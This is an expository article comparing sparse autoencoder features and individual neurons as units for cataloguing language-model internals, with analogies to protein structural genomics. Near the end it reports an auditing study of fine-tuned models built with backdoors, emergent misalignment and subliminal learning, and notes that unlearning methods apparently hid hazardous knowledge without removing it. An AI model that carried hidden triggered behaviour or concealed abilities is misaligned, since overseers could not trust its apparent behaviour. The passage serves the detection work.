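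Absorption appeared in every one of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and there was more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. All the tests concerned spelling, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rates may differ for other properties. Absorption is still a serious problem for a catalogue, because an entry for deception could have exceptions missing from its label, and a researcher who looked only at the passages where the feature was most active would not see them.

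### Different starting points

An SAE starts training with random weights. If a network has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, the starting weights should not affect which features an SAE learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random initialization. The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They did this once for the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations and once for the weights it uses to detect each feature. They counted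 a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in no other. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the shared portion was 30%. Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The closest match in the other SAE seemed to concern punctuation. Someone reading only one of the catalogues would have found nothing wrong with it, but would have missed interpretable features in the other.

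The threshold is, if anything, lenient. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. The diagonal in the worked example lies at 45 degrees to each axis, so it would pass as a match for either one. A "blue square" feature made of equal parts blue and square could therefore count as the same feature as "blue".

How much this matters depends on which features fail to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable features were rarer, and their labels more often described fragments of words or punctuation. Removing stable features from the reconstruction had a much larger effect than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four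 times as many unstable features to make up for their rarity.

The unstable features were more than noise, because together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions changed. This could happen because a plane has infinitely many pairs of axes, and an SAE describing points in it may settle on a different pair each time. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though they were all true features of the data. For features like these, a catalogue would do better to list the plane than particular directions in it.

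Longer training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The original SAE design left less than 1% of features unstable but rebuilt the activations less accurately, so a stable list is not necessarily a better one. Stability does seem to measure something real, because nearly all of it disappeared in a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written labels could still score well in that experiment.

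How well an SAE reconstructs its input is a poor guide to whether it has learned the same features as another SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction nearly as good as the reference, but only 2% of the features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that the features from smaller and larger samples must converge as the data grow, provided that every best solution contains the same features, a condition that the other experiments put in doubt.

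### A test with known features

In all these experiments on language models, nobody knows the true features. When two SAEs disagree, either at least one has failed to find them or there are none to find, and we can't tell which. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data with 256 known features, packed into 64 dimensions as random directions. Each feature was active in about one of every 32 samples, except for some much rarer ones that occurred only together with a partner. An SAE counted as successful if each of the 256 features had its own learned direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

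None of the 200 fits succeeded. The SAEs matched an individual feature in only 215 of 51,200 possible cases. They also did not learn composites of two features, which theory suggests an ideal solution would learn when features are nested. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but mostly from features that pointed somewhere between the individual features and the composites, with 10 to 28 times as many active at once as in the true description. Training one group for twice as long changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further fits with a more common training method produced no recovery.

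This clearly shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly with almost entirely wrong features. It is weaker evidence about the SAEs that researchers use today. Plascencia tested only the original design, without the later changes meant to correct its known faults, and does not argue that recovery is impossible. The learned descriptions were hardly sparse, with up to 48% of the features active at once. The data were also crowded, with up to eight features active on average in 64 dimensions, whereas the SAE that recovered all its features for Chanin and colleagues had only four features to find in 50 dimensions.

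### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think that networks do have a unique set of features and that the variation among SAEs is compatible with it. They begin from a postulate. For any text x, the network's activation vector is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each aᵢ is a fixed direction and each zᵢ(x) is a strength that is zero or positive. M is the number of features, and at most K of them are active on any text. The directions must also be far enough from cancelling one another. Formally, if A is the table whose columns are the aᵢ, there is a positive number γ such that

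‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This guarantees that the strengths can be worked out from the activation. If two different lists with K active features each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries, and A would turn it into zero, which the inequality forbids.

They then prove that no efficient rival exists. Take any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and rebuilds every activation exactly. It must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any of the following holds:

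- it has the same M and the same K;
- it has a smaller K;
- it has fewer features, and its K is less than twice the original.

A smaller dictionary is therefore possible only if some texts need at least twice as many active features.

The theorem also requires the data to be rich. For every set of K features, there must be texts that use those features in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because its two features were always equally strong when they occurred together. Adding the diagonal could therefore reduce K from 2 to 1 without contradicting the theorem. If activations such as (1, 2) and (3, 1) also occurred, the diagonal alone could not rebuild them, and K would go back to 2.

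Richness is a strong assumption for language because it requires every set of K features to occur together without any others. No word is both "short" and "long", and the feature for "short" never occurs without the one for "starts with S". The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't cover nested features, which cause absorption. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are not strictly unique in that case, but argue that the alternatives would still be active on the same texts. The theorem also uses the number of active features, while the original SAE penalty is the sum of their strengths. Even on rich data, adding the diagonal would still lower that penalty. For example, the penalty for rebuilding (1, 2) is 3 with the axes alone and about 2.41 with the diagonal as well.

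No SAE is wide enough to hold every feature, so the theory needs a second result, the recovery principle. Order the features by prevalence, the share of texts on which each is active, and write pᵢ for the prevalence of feature i. A dictionary of width m whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible will contain a close match for feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. In words, an SAE finds the features that are common compared with all those it has no room for. The result assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart and that the researcher has set the right number of active features, though a further theorem extends it to simple families of nested features. The guarantee is modest. If prevalence falls off as 1/i², it covers a number of features proportional to √m, which for a width of 4,096 is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations,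 SAEs recovered much more than that.

Peng and colleagues tested the principle's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072.

**Features should persist as the dictionary widens.** About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five wider dictionaries, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching features by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

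**SAEs trained on different text should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across pairs of training sets. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. The SAE directions are therefore unlikely to have matched merely because the texts were similar.

**Broad features that split should come back.** In the narrowest dictionary, one feature covered words beginning with "a". At width 2,048, the corresponding feature caught only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because narrower features covered those words instead. At 131,072, it again caught over 90% of both, alongside separate features for "ab" and "ap". The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active features as the widest, which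 suggests that much of what others have called splitting comes from too strict a limit on the number of active features.

These results seriously weaken the view that SAE features are arbitrary. If a dictionary's width alone determined how features were divided, most features in a narrow dictionary would not survive five doublings of its width. But the tests check the predictions rather than the postulate itself, and something weaker than the postulate could explain the results. Mentioning jazz is a distinct property of a text, so a method that looks for common, separable properties of text may find it repeatedly whether or not the network treats it as a unit. The tests also don't cover the inner layers of text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which are the source of the contrary evidence on real networks.

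### Why the figures differ

The matching rates look contradictory until one sees what each experiment changed and what it counted as a match.

| Network | What differed between the SAEs | What had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Random start | Direction and detecting weights | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random start | Direction and detecting weights | 30% |
| GPT-2 | Random start | Direction | 75% on average |
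| Gemma 2 2B | 50 or 500 million training tokens | Direction and detecting weights | 29% |
| Embedding models | Width (4,096 against each wider one) | Direction | 69% and 73% |
| Embedding models | Training text | Direction | 26–59% |

Some of the spread probably comes from the stricter test in three of the rows, but dictionary width also matters. A feature from a dictionary of 4,096 has up to 131,072 possible matches in a wider one, while the Llama SAEs were compared on all of their 131,000 features, including the rarest. By the recovery principle, an SAE should find rare features least reliably, and GPT-2's unstable features were rarer than its stable ones.

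Some of the two sides' findings agree. Leask and colleagues showed that narrow dictionaries miss features that wider ones contain, as the recovery principle predicts. The two sides disagree about what a wide dictionary adds. Leask and colleagues expect more composites such as "blue square", while Peng and colleagues expect composites to break up into their parts once the dictionary is wide enough and the number of active features is right. The evidence so far supports a core of common features that most SAEs will find, but it doesn't settle whether there is a definite list of the rarer ones.

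Biologists have found a similar disagreement. AlphaFold's database contains many groups of proteins with identical sequences, and Lau and colleagues found that in about 42% of these groups the predicted structures differed by more than one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. In one case they differed by nearly 65 ångströms. Lau and colleagues suspect random choices in the prediction process, among other causes. Biologists still think these proteins have a definite structure, because a laboratory can crystallize one and see which prediction was right.

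Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the crystal. Steering, the obvious substitute, cannot distinguish a composite from its parts. Pushing an activation along the diagonal is the same as pushing it equally along both axes, so the network's output changes in the same way whether the catalogue lists one feature or two.

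## Neurons as a list of parts given in advance

A researcher who catalogues neurons does not have to find them first. The language model Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, 12,288 in each of its 36 layers, and everyone who downloads the model gets the same neurons in the same order. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) vary with the researcher's choices and the random initialization, so a list of neurons is much more like a gene list than a list of SAE features is.

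A researcher can also test every item on a finite list. The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model named someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. Nobody could test all of the model's features this way, because there is no agreed list of them.

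A list of parts can be finite and the same for everyone, yet still contain the wrong things. If a biologist cut a genome into numbered stretches of fifty bases, hardly any of them would be genes. The case for cataloguing neurons therefore depends on evidence that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe.

### From InceptionV1 to learned features

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 into families by what they seemed to detect, such as edges at a certain angle, contrasts of colour, or curves. A neuron in such a network is a small filter that the network applies all over the image. To see what a neuron detects, researchers collected the photographs that activated it most and generated images that activated it strongly. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) credits such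 visualisations with significant success in explaining single neurons and in showing how they combine into more complex behaviour.

Neurons in the later layers were harder to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron was in one of these layers, and Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Neurons in language models seemed just as hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. The same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. By OpenAI's most generous measure, only about 1.7% were interpretable. Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to SAEs.

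*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples in language models of both superposition and neurons devoted to one concept. But a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both features, even though the network has room for both and they never interfere. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) still started from the neuron but separated its roles by circuit, meaning the group of connected components involved in each role.

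### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that he and his colleagues had misread their own evidence. He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron by looking at the neurons it connects to and the images that activate it. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, he concluded that the neuron detects a sharp V shape that spreads outwards. Fox faces also activate it, as do some rising flames and jets of water, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it.

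This description accounts for the foxes, the flames and the shapes that suppress the neuron, so it is more than a new name for an odd mixture. But he arrived at it by looking at those same responses, so drawings of V shapes that resemble no familiar object would be a better test.

Another well-known piece of evidence for superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this stored the car feature in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron takes that combination as input, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

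He also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. DeepTech深科技 reports that detectors for curves at particular angles gave way to detectors for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings. If superposition were the explanation, the ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things. He also found 99–100% of the neurons easy to interpret in the last layer of ConvNeXt, a newer design of similar size trained on the same data.

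These experiments make InceptionV1 a poor example of superposition, but they concern image classifiers and rely on judgements of what is easy to interpret.

### Circuits built from neurons

For language models, the first of the 2026 studies appeared in January. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on a test of grammar. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes". The researchers scored each component for its influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness:

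F = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. Its value is m_full for the intact model, m_none when every component is set to its average, and m_circuit when only the circuit works normally. If these are 5, 1 and 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. For a second measure, the circuit's components are set to their averages and the rest work normally. This measure should be close to 0, because the components outside a good circuit cannot do the task.

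About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, so circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. A better way of scoring influence removed the remaining difference.

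Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons do better because each goes through its own non-linear step. Suppose two neurons have scores of 1 and −1, and the step replaces negative numbers with zero, giving (1, 0). If the same scores are measured along axes turned by 45 degrees, they become (0, −√2), and the step gives (0, 0). The result depends on the axes, so the neurons' own axes differ from most other directions. Training may therefore tend to line concepts up with them, though nothing guarantees it.

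A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that anyone can understand them. A neuron could be vital to verb agreement and also have a dozen other functions. Arora and colleagues addressed meaning more directly when they repeated the experiment in which a model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups of learned features Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

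The researchers chose these neurons by hand, which limits how far the findings apply to neurons in general. They left out nine in ten of the traced neurons and had also excluded 12 others manually. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One main job in each direction

A neuron in many current language models can push the running sum in two opposite directions. It has two lists of reading weights, g and u, and its activation is

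a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the running sum after rescaling. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which barely changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first score therefore works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds its fixed vector backwards with considerable force. If g · x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3.

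Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate poles. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs could therefore count twice toward the 90%.

Cammarata also has a broad idea of what counts as one job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" began to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect offshoots of what it already detects. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

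He accepts that the percentages depend on where one draws the line, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. This is a good answer to the superposition hypothesis, according to which unrelated things share a neuron only because they don't interfere. It is less helpful to a researcher who needs to know what the neuron's activity means in a particular text, because the label then has to cover every offshoot.

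DeepTech深科技 describes one test that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a single concept. AI agents used the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new examples that should activate each neuron, and others that were close in meaning but should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, 76% of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but they also fail fairly often.

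### Descriptions that predict activity

Tigges and colleagues report more measurements in the paper accompanying the neuron atlas. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers of such a model divide most of their neurons into groups called experts, and a trained part of the network called the router selects a few experts for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. For the remaining strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons had driven each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. By this method, two passages about different subjects can fall under the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

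AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them in words. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a crude description like "mentions Colorado" would rule out nearly all of it. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values that a model had predicted for each token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair.

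inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the figure for weak activations leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the rule that Tigges and colleagues used, instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

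The same post reports tests on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Numbers this large make it very hard in practice to follow a large model's reasoning neuron by neuron. The individual neurons could still be easy to interpret, since each could have a single job no matter how many are needed. The post announces a separate study of labels to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

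### What a neuron adds

A neuron may have a simple output even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both, it makes the model more likely to produce "John", an effect it has only when its activation is negative. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name.

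Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result answers a narrower question than Cammarata's, although it sounds stronger. The "John" neuron passes their test even though its inputs share only the name. A neuron with unrelated concepts in its two directions can also pass, because it can't add its vector forwards and backwards at the same time.

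The result also depends on how one translates a vector into words. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which relates a model's intermediate activations to the concepts they represent. It does this by averaging many measurements of how small changes at one point in the network affect later points. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *The J++ Lens* that some token positions give very noisy measurements, which can corrupt the average. Although a neuron's output vector comes straight from the weights, interpreting it still requires a tool that researchers have fitted to text.

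### Rare jobs and scattered facts

Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are polysemantic. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Such modes have little effect on averages, and a sample of text can easily miss them. If a neuron's second mode appeared once in a billion tokens, a corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain only about ten examples. The AI agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of that size. This supports the descriptions, but it also means that the corpus did not include the inputs that activate those neurons most.

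For this reason, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants to see results on stranger text: gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). People hope interpretability will reveal behaviour nobody anticipated, so ordinary text is the least informative kind to test it on.

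In Cammarata's experience, a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually turn out to be related on closer inspection. His neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated jobs, until he noticed that it often detected that "boat" was about to come next. The tool had looked only at the preceding text. This is a reasonable answer about second jobs that someone has found, but it can't account for those that have never appeared in a sample.

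Critics of neurons have also pointed out that a single fact seems to be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They reply that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it. This seems right to the extent that the neurons behind other facts are also related to them. DNA replication takes many proteins too, and biologists still consider proteins the right parts to list. But a catalogue of neurons won't have an entry for each thing the model knows.

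### Parts that are not neurons

A list of neurons leaves out the attention heads. A researcher could add them, but the methods that work for neurons don't explain them. Arora and colleagues' tracing method, for example, holds each head's pattern of attention fixed. Its circuits can show a head moving information from one word to another, but not why the head read from the first word.

The running sum is a harder problem because it has no units of its own to list. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs there but not among the neurons. She reasons that compression is much more useful in the running sum, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites a method for splitting MLP weights into parts, which found fewer active parts than there are neurons. If she is right,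 the neurons could be a good list of the parts that calculate, but the signals passing between them would still overlap. Researchers would then need learned directions, or something like the J-lens, to read those signals.

Each entry in a gene list also gives a protein's sequence, which largely determines the protein's fold. A neuron's entry gives its weights, which determine exactly how it will respond to any running sum. But researchers have to learn by experiment which running sums occur when the model reads ordinary text, and what those sums mean. *Neuron Persona Library* has an entry for every neuron in Qwen3-8B, but each entry describes the model's answers to one question, and the paper warns that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. Another AI model wrote the labels, and no person has checked them.

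## When one described part can stand for many

The entries for Qwen3-8B's neurons describe only that model. If none of them applied to the next model, researchers would have to start again with each new release. Structural biologists had a similar problem because there were far more proteins than they could crystallize. They solved the structure of one protein and used it to represent related proteins.

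### One structure per family

Related proteins usually keep the same fold long after their sequences have diverged. Biologists measure this divergence by sequence identity, the share of positions at which two aligned chains have the same amino acid. Two chains of 200 amino acids with 30% identity match at only 60 positions, yet they nearly always have the same fold. The goal of structural genomics, according to *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, was to determine the structure of every protein that a genome encodes.

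In homology modelling, a program aligns a protein's sequence with that of a related protein whose structure is known, called the template. It copies the path of the template's chain wherever the sequences line up and replaces the side groups of the amino acids that differ. It guesses the shape of any stretch that the template lacks. The resulting protein model is less accurate when the two sequences are less alike.

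The centres chose which proteins to solve in roughly this way:

1. **Sort known sequences into families.** Pfam, a database of protein families, listed 7,677 of them in February 2005.
2. **Set aside families with a solved member.** This removed 2,736 families, or 36%. Programs such as BLAST could also compare each candidate with every protein of known structure, to catch relatives that the database had missed.
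3. **Rank the rest by size.** A structure from a larger family lets biologists model more proteins. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* describes one such plan, Pfam5000, which drew its targets from the 5,000 largest families.
4. **Pick a member that the laboratory can handle.** Almost any member will do for the fold, so the centres could favour proteins that were easy to produce and crystallize.
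5. **Solve it and model its relatives.**

The Pfam figures come from *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006) by Chandonia and Brenner, who worked at one of the PSI's centres. By their count, the PSI's nine pilot centres had solved the first structure in 211 families by early 2005. Those families had 30,360 members in total, so each of these structures stood for about 144 proteins on average.

### How many of the structures were new

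The PSI's record looks very different depending on what counts as a new structure. The 2007 *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, from the institute that funded the PSI (NIGMS), used a count that gives less weight to any chain with 25% or more sequence identity to related structures. Chandonia and Brenner used several other measures, on data that ended two years earlier.

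| What counted as new | PSI | Other laboratories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, with less weight for relatives | 71% | 16% | NIGMS |
| Chains with under 30% identity to any solved protein | 57% | 11% | Chandonia and Brenner |
| First structure in a Pfam family | 20% | 5% | Chandonia and Brenner |
| Domains with a new fold or superfamily | 16% | 4% | Chandonia and Brenner |

A superfamily is a group of families whose common origin is usually visible only in their structures. The PSI's share falls from 71% to 16% as the standard gets stricter, but it remains roughly four to five times that of other laboratories.

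That ratio mostly reflects what the laboratories were trying to do. More than 70% of the domains that ordinary structural biologists had solved in the previous ten years came from proteins whose structure was already known, which they were studying again with, for example, a mutation or a bound molecule. So target selection worked, though less well than its designers had hoped. In 2000, Brenner and Michael Levitt had predicted that centres which avoided relatives of solved proteins might find a new fold or superfamily about 40% of the time. At four of the nine PSI centres, more than half of the structures had at least 30% identity to one already solved.

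Also counting the modelled proteins shows more clearly what the selection achieved. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (2014) found that experiments and reliable models together covered 40% of the amino acids in known proteins, up from 30% ten years earlier. Structural genomics contributed about half of the increase with only about a tenth of the new structures. On those figures, each of its structures added on average about nine times as much coverage as a structure from elsewhere.

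### What a relative cannot tell

A template at 30% sequence identity gives the fold, but many uses of a structure need more detail. The NIGMS panel warned that structural details diverge once sequence identity drops below about 80%, even at active sites, where an enzyme holds the molecule it works on. A drug has to fit such a site closely, so drug designers need the structure of the actual target or a very close relative, often with a particular molecule already bound. The panel also thought that homology modelling could not reliably predict how a protein changes shape or how other molecules dock with it.

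The institute's director, Jeremy Berg, replied that a model's value depends on the question. A rough model can show where in a protein a disease mutation lies, even if it is useless for working out a chemical interaction. Both were right, since they had different uses in mind. Biologists can extend a description from one protein to another only for the properties shared by proteins as closely related as those two.

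### What would count as a family of components

Protein families save work because biologists can recognize a family before they have solved the structure of any member. Interpretability researchers have also sorted neurons into families, but mostly by what the neurons do. They have to describe a neuron before they can place it in such a family, so the sorting saves no work. They need a rule that lets a program match a new component to one that someone has already described.

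**Correlated activations.** A researcher runs both models on the same text and records the two components' activations, a and b, at each position. Their correlation is the average of

((a − mean of a) / σₐ) × ((b − mean of b) / σ_b)

where σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much an activation varies. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. If the models cut text into different tokens, the researcher first has to line the tokens up.

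**Similar directions.** The researcher compares the vectors that the components add to the running sum, using the cosine of the angle between them.

A researcher can judge whether components have similar effects on output by comparing the tokens that each makes more likely, or the changes in the model's answers when each is ablated or steered.

These rules can disagree about the same pair. Suppose two networks are identical except that someone has rotated the axes of the second one's running sum and adjusted its weights to compensate. Every neuron keeps its activations and its effect on the output, but a neuron that adds (1, 0) in the first network may add (0, 1) in the second, and the cosine between these vectors is 0. Independently trained models have no common axes, and their vectors may not even have the same number of entries. Comparing directions therefore makes sense only for models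 that share a starting point, or after someone has fitted a translation between them.

Comparing neurons by their activations can also give different matches from comparing them by their effects. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron adds the name in questions about both password-cracking software and the fourth Gospel. Another model might use one neuron for the software and another for the Gospel. All three neurons match if they are compared by the name they add. But if the two subjects are rare and equally common, and all three neurons are either fully on or off, each new neuron's activations have a correlation of about 0.71 with the original's and almost none with the other new neuron's. With a cut-off of 0.7, both new neurons would belong to the original's family but not to each other's.

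### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Developers usually fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on new text, for example to make it follow instructions. The fine-tuned version starts with the base model's weights and keeps its neurons in the same order. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 therefore started as a copy of the neuron in the same position in the base model. Researchers can pair the two without a matching rule, but fine-tuning may have changed what the neuron does.

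In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model. Researchers had built the fine-tuned models to have known faults. Some had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Still others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had. Their comparisons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

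Researchers examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, a base model's catalogue can reveal abilities that a fine-tuned version no longer shows when asked directly.

An experiment with GPT-2 suggests that a model's mechanisms depend on its earlier training as well as its task. *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* compared two versions of GPT-2 on a decision-making task adapted from neuroscience. The fine-tuned version relied heavily on what it had learned before, especially in its later layers, while the version trained on the task from scratch developed different mechanisms. This was one small model and one artificial task, but the comparison is well suited to the question because both versions had the same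 architecture and task.

SAE features do not inherit a position, because the SAE is a separate model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning and trained the SAE further to follow how each feature changed. In this way, the researchers created a line of descent for the features too.

Because a fine-tuned model descends from its base model, the base model's label for a neuron is a good first guess at what the same neuron does after fine-tuning. The guess is least reliable where fine-tuning has changed something, and those changes are what someone looking for a backdoor needs to find. For an auditor, the difference between the two versions of a neuron may therefore be more useful than the label.

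### Neurons that recur without common descent

Independently trained models have no common ancestor as related proteins do. Any likeness between their components is closer to convergent evolution, as with the fins of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar demands. Training on similar text, with the same task of predicting it, could make networks alike in this way. For proteins, the SCOP database distinguishes the two kinds of likeness by placing domains in the same superfamily if they show signs of common origin, and only in the same fold if they share a structural arrangement without such signs.

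In 2023, Anthropic reported that learned features were largely universal across models, so lessons from one model might apply to others. Neurons in language models were much less universal in the first measurements. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seeds, the starting points for the random choices in training. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations, and some had recognizable roles, such as switching off an attention head.

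Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at several points in training. To allow for chance, they took a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other model and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. A neuron with a best match of 0.65 and a chance value of 0.2 has an excess of 0.45, so it would not count as universal.

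| Cut-off for excess correlation | Universal neurons, three-quarters of the way through training |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% |

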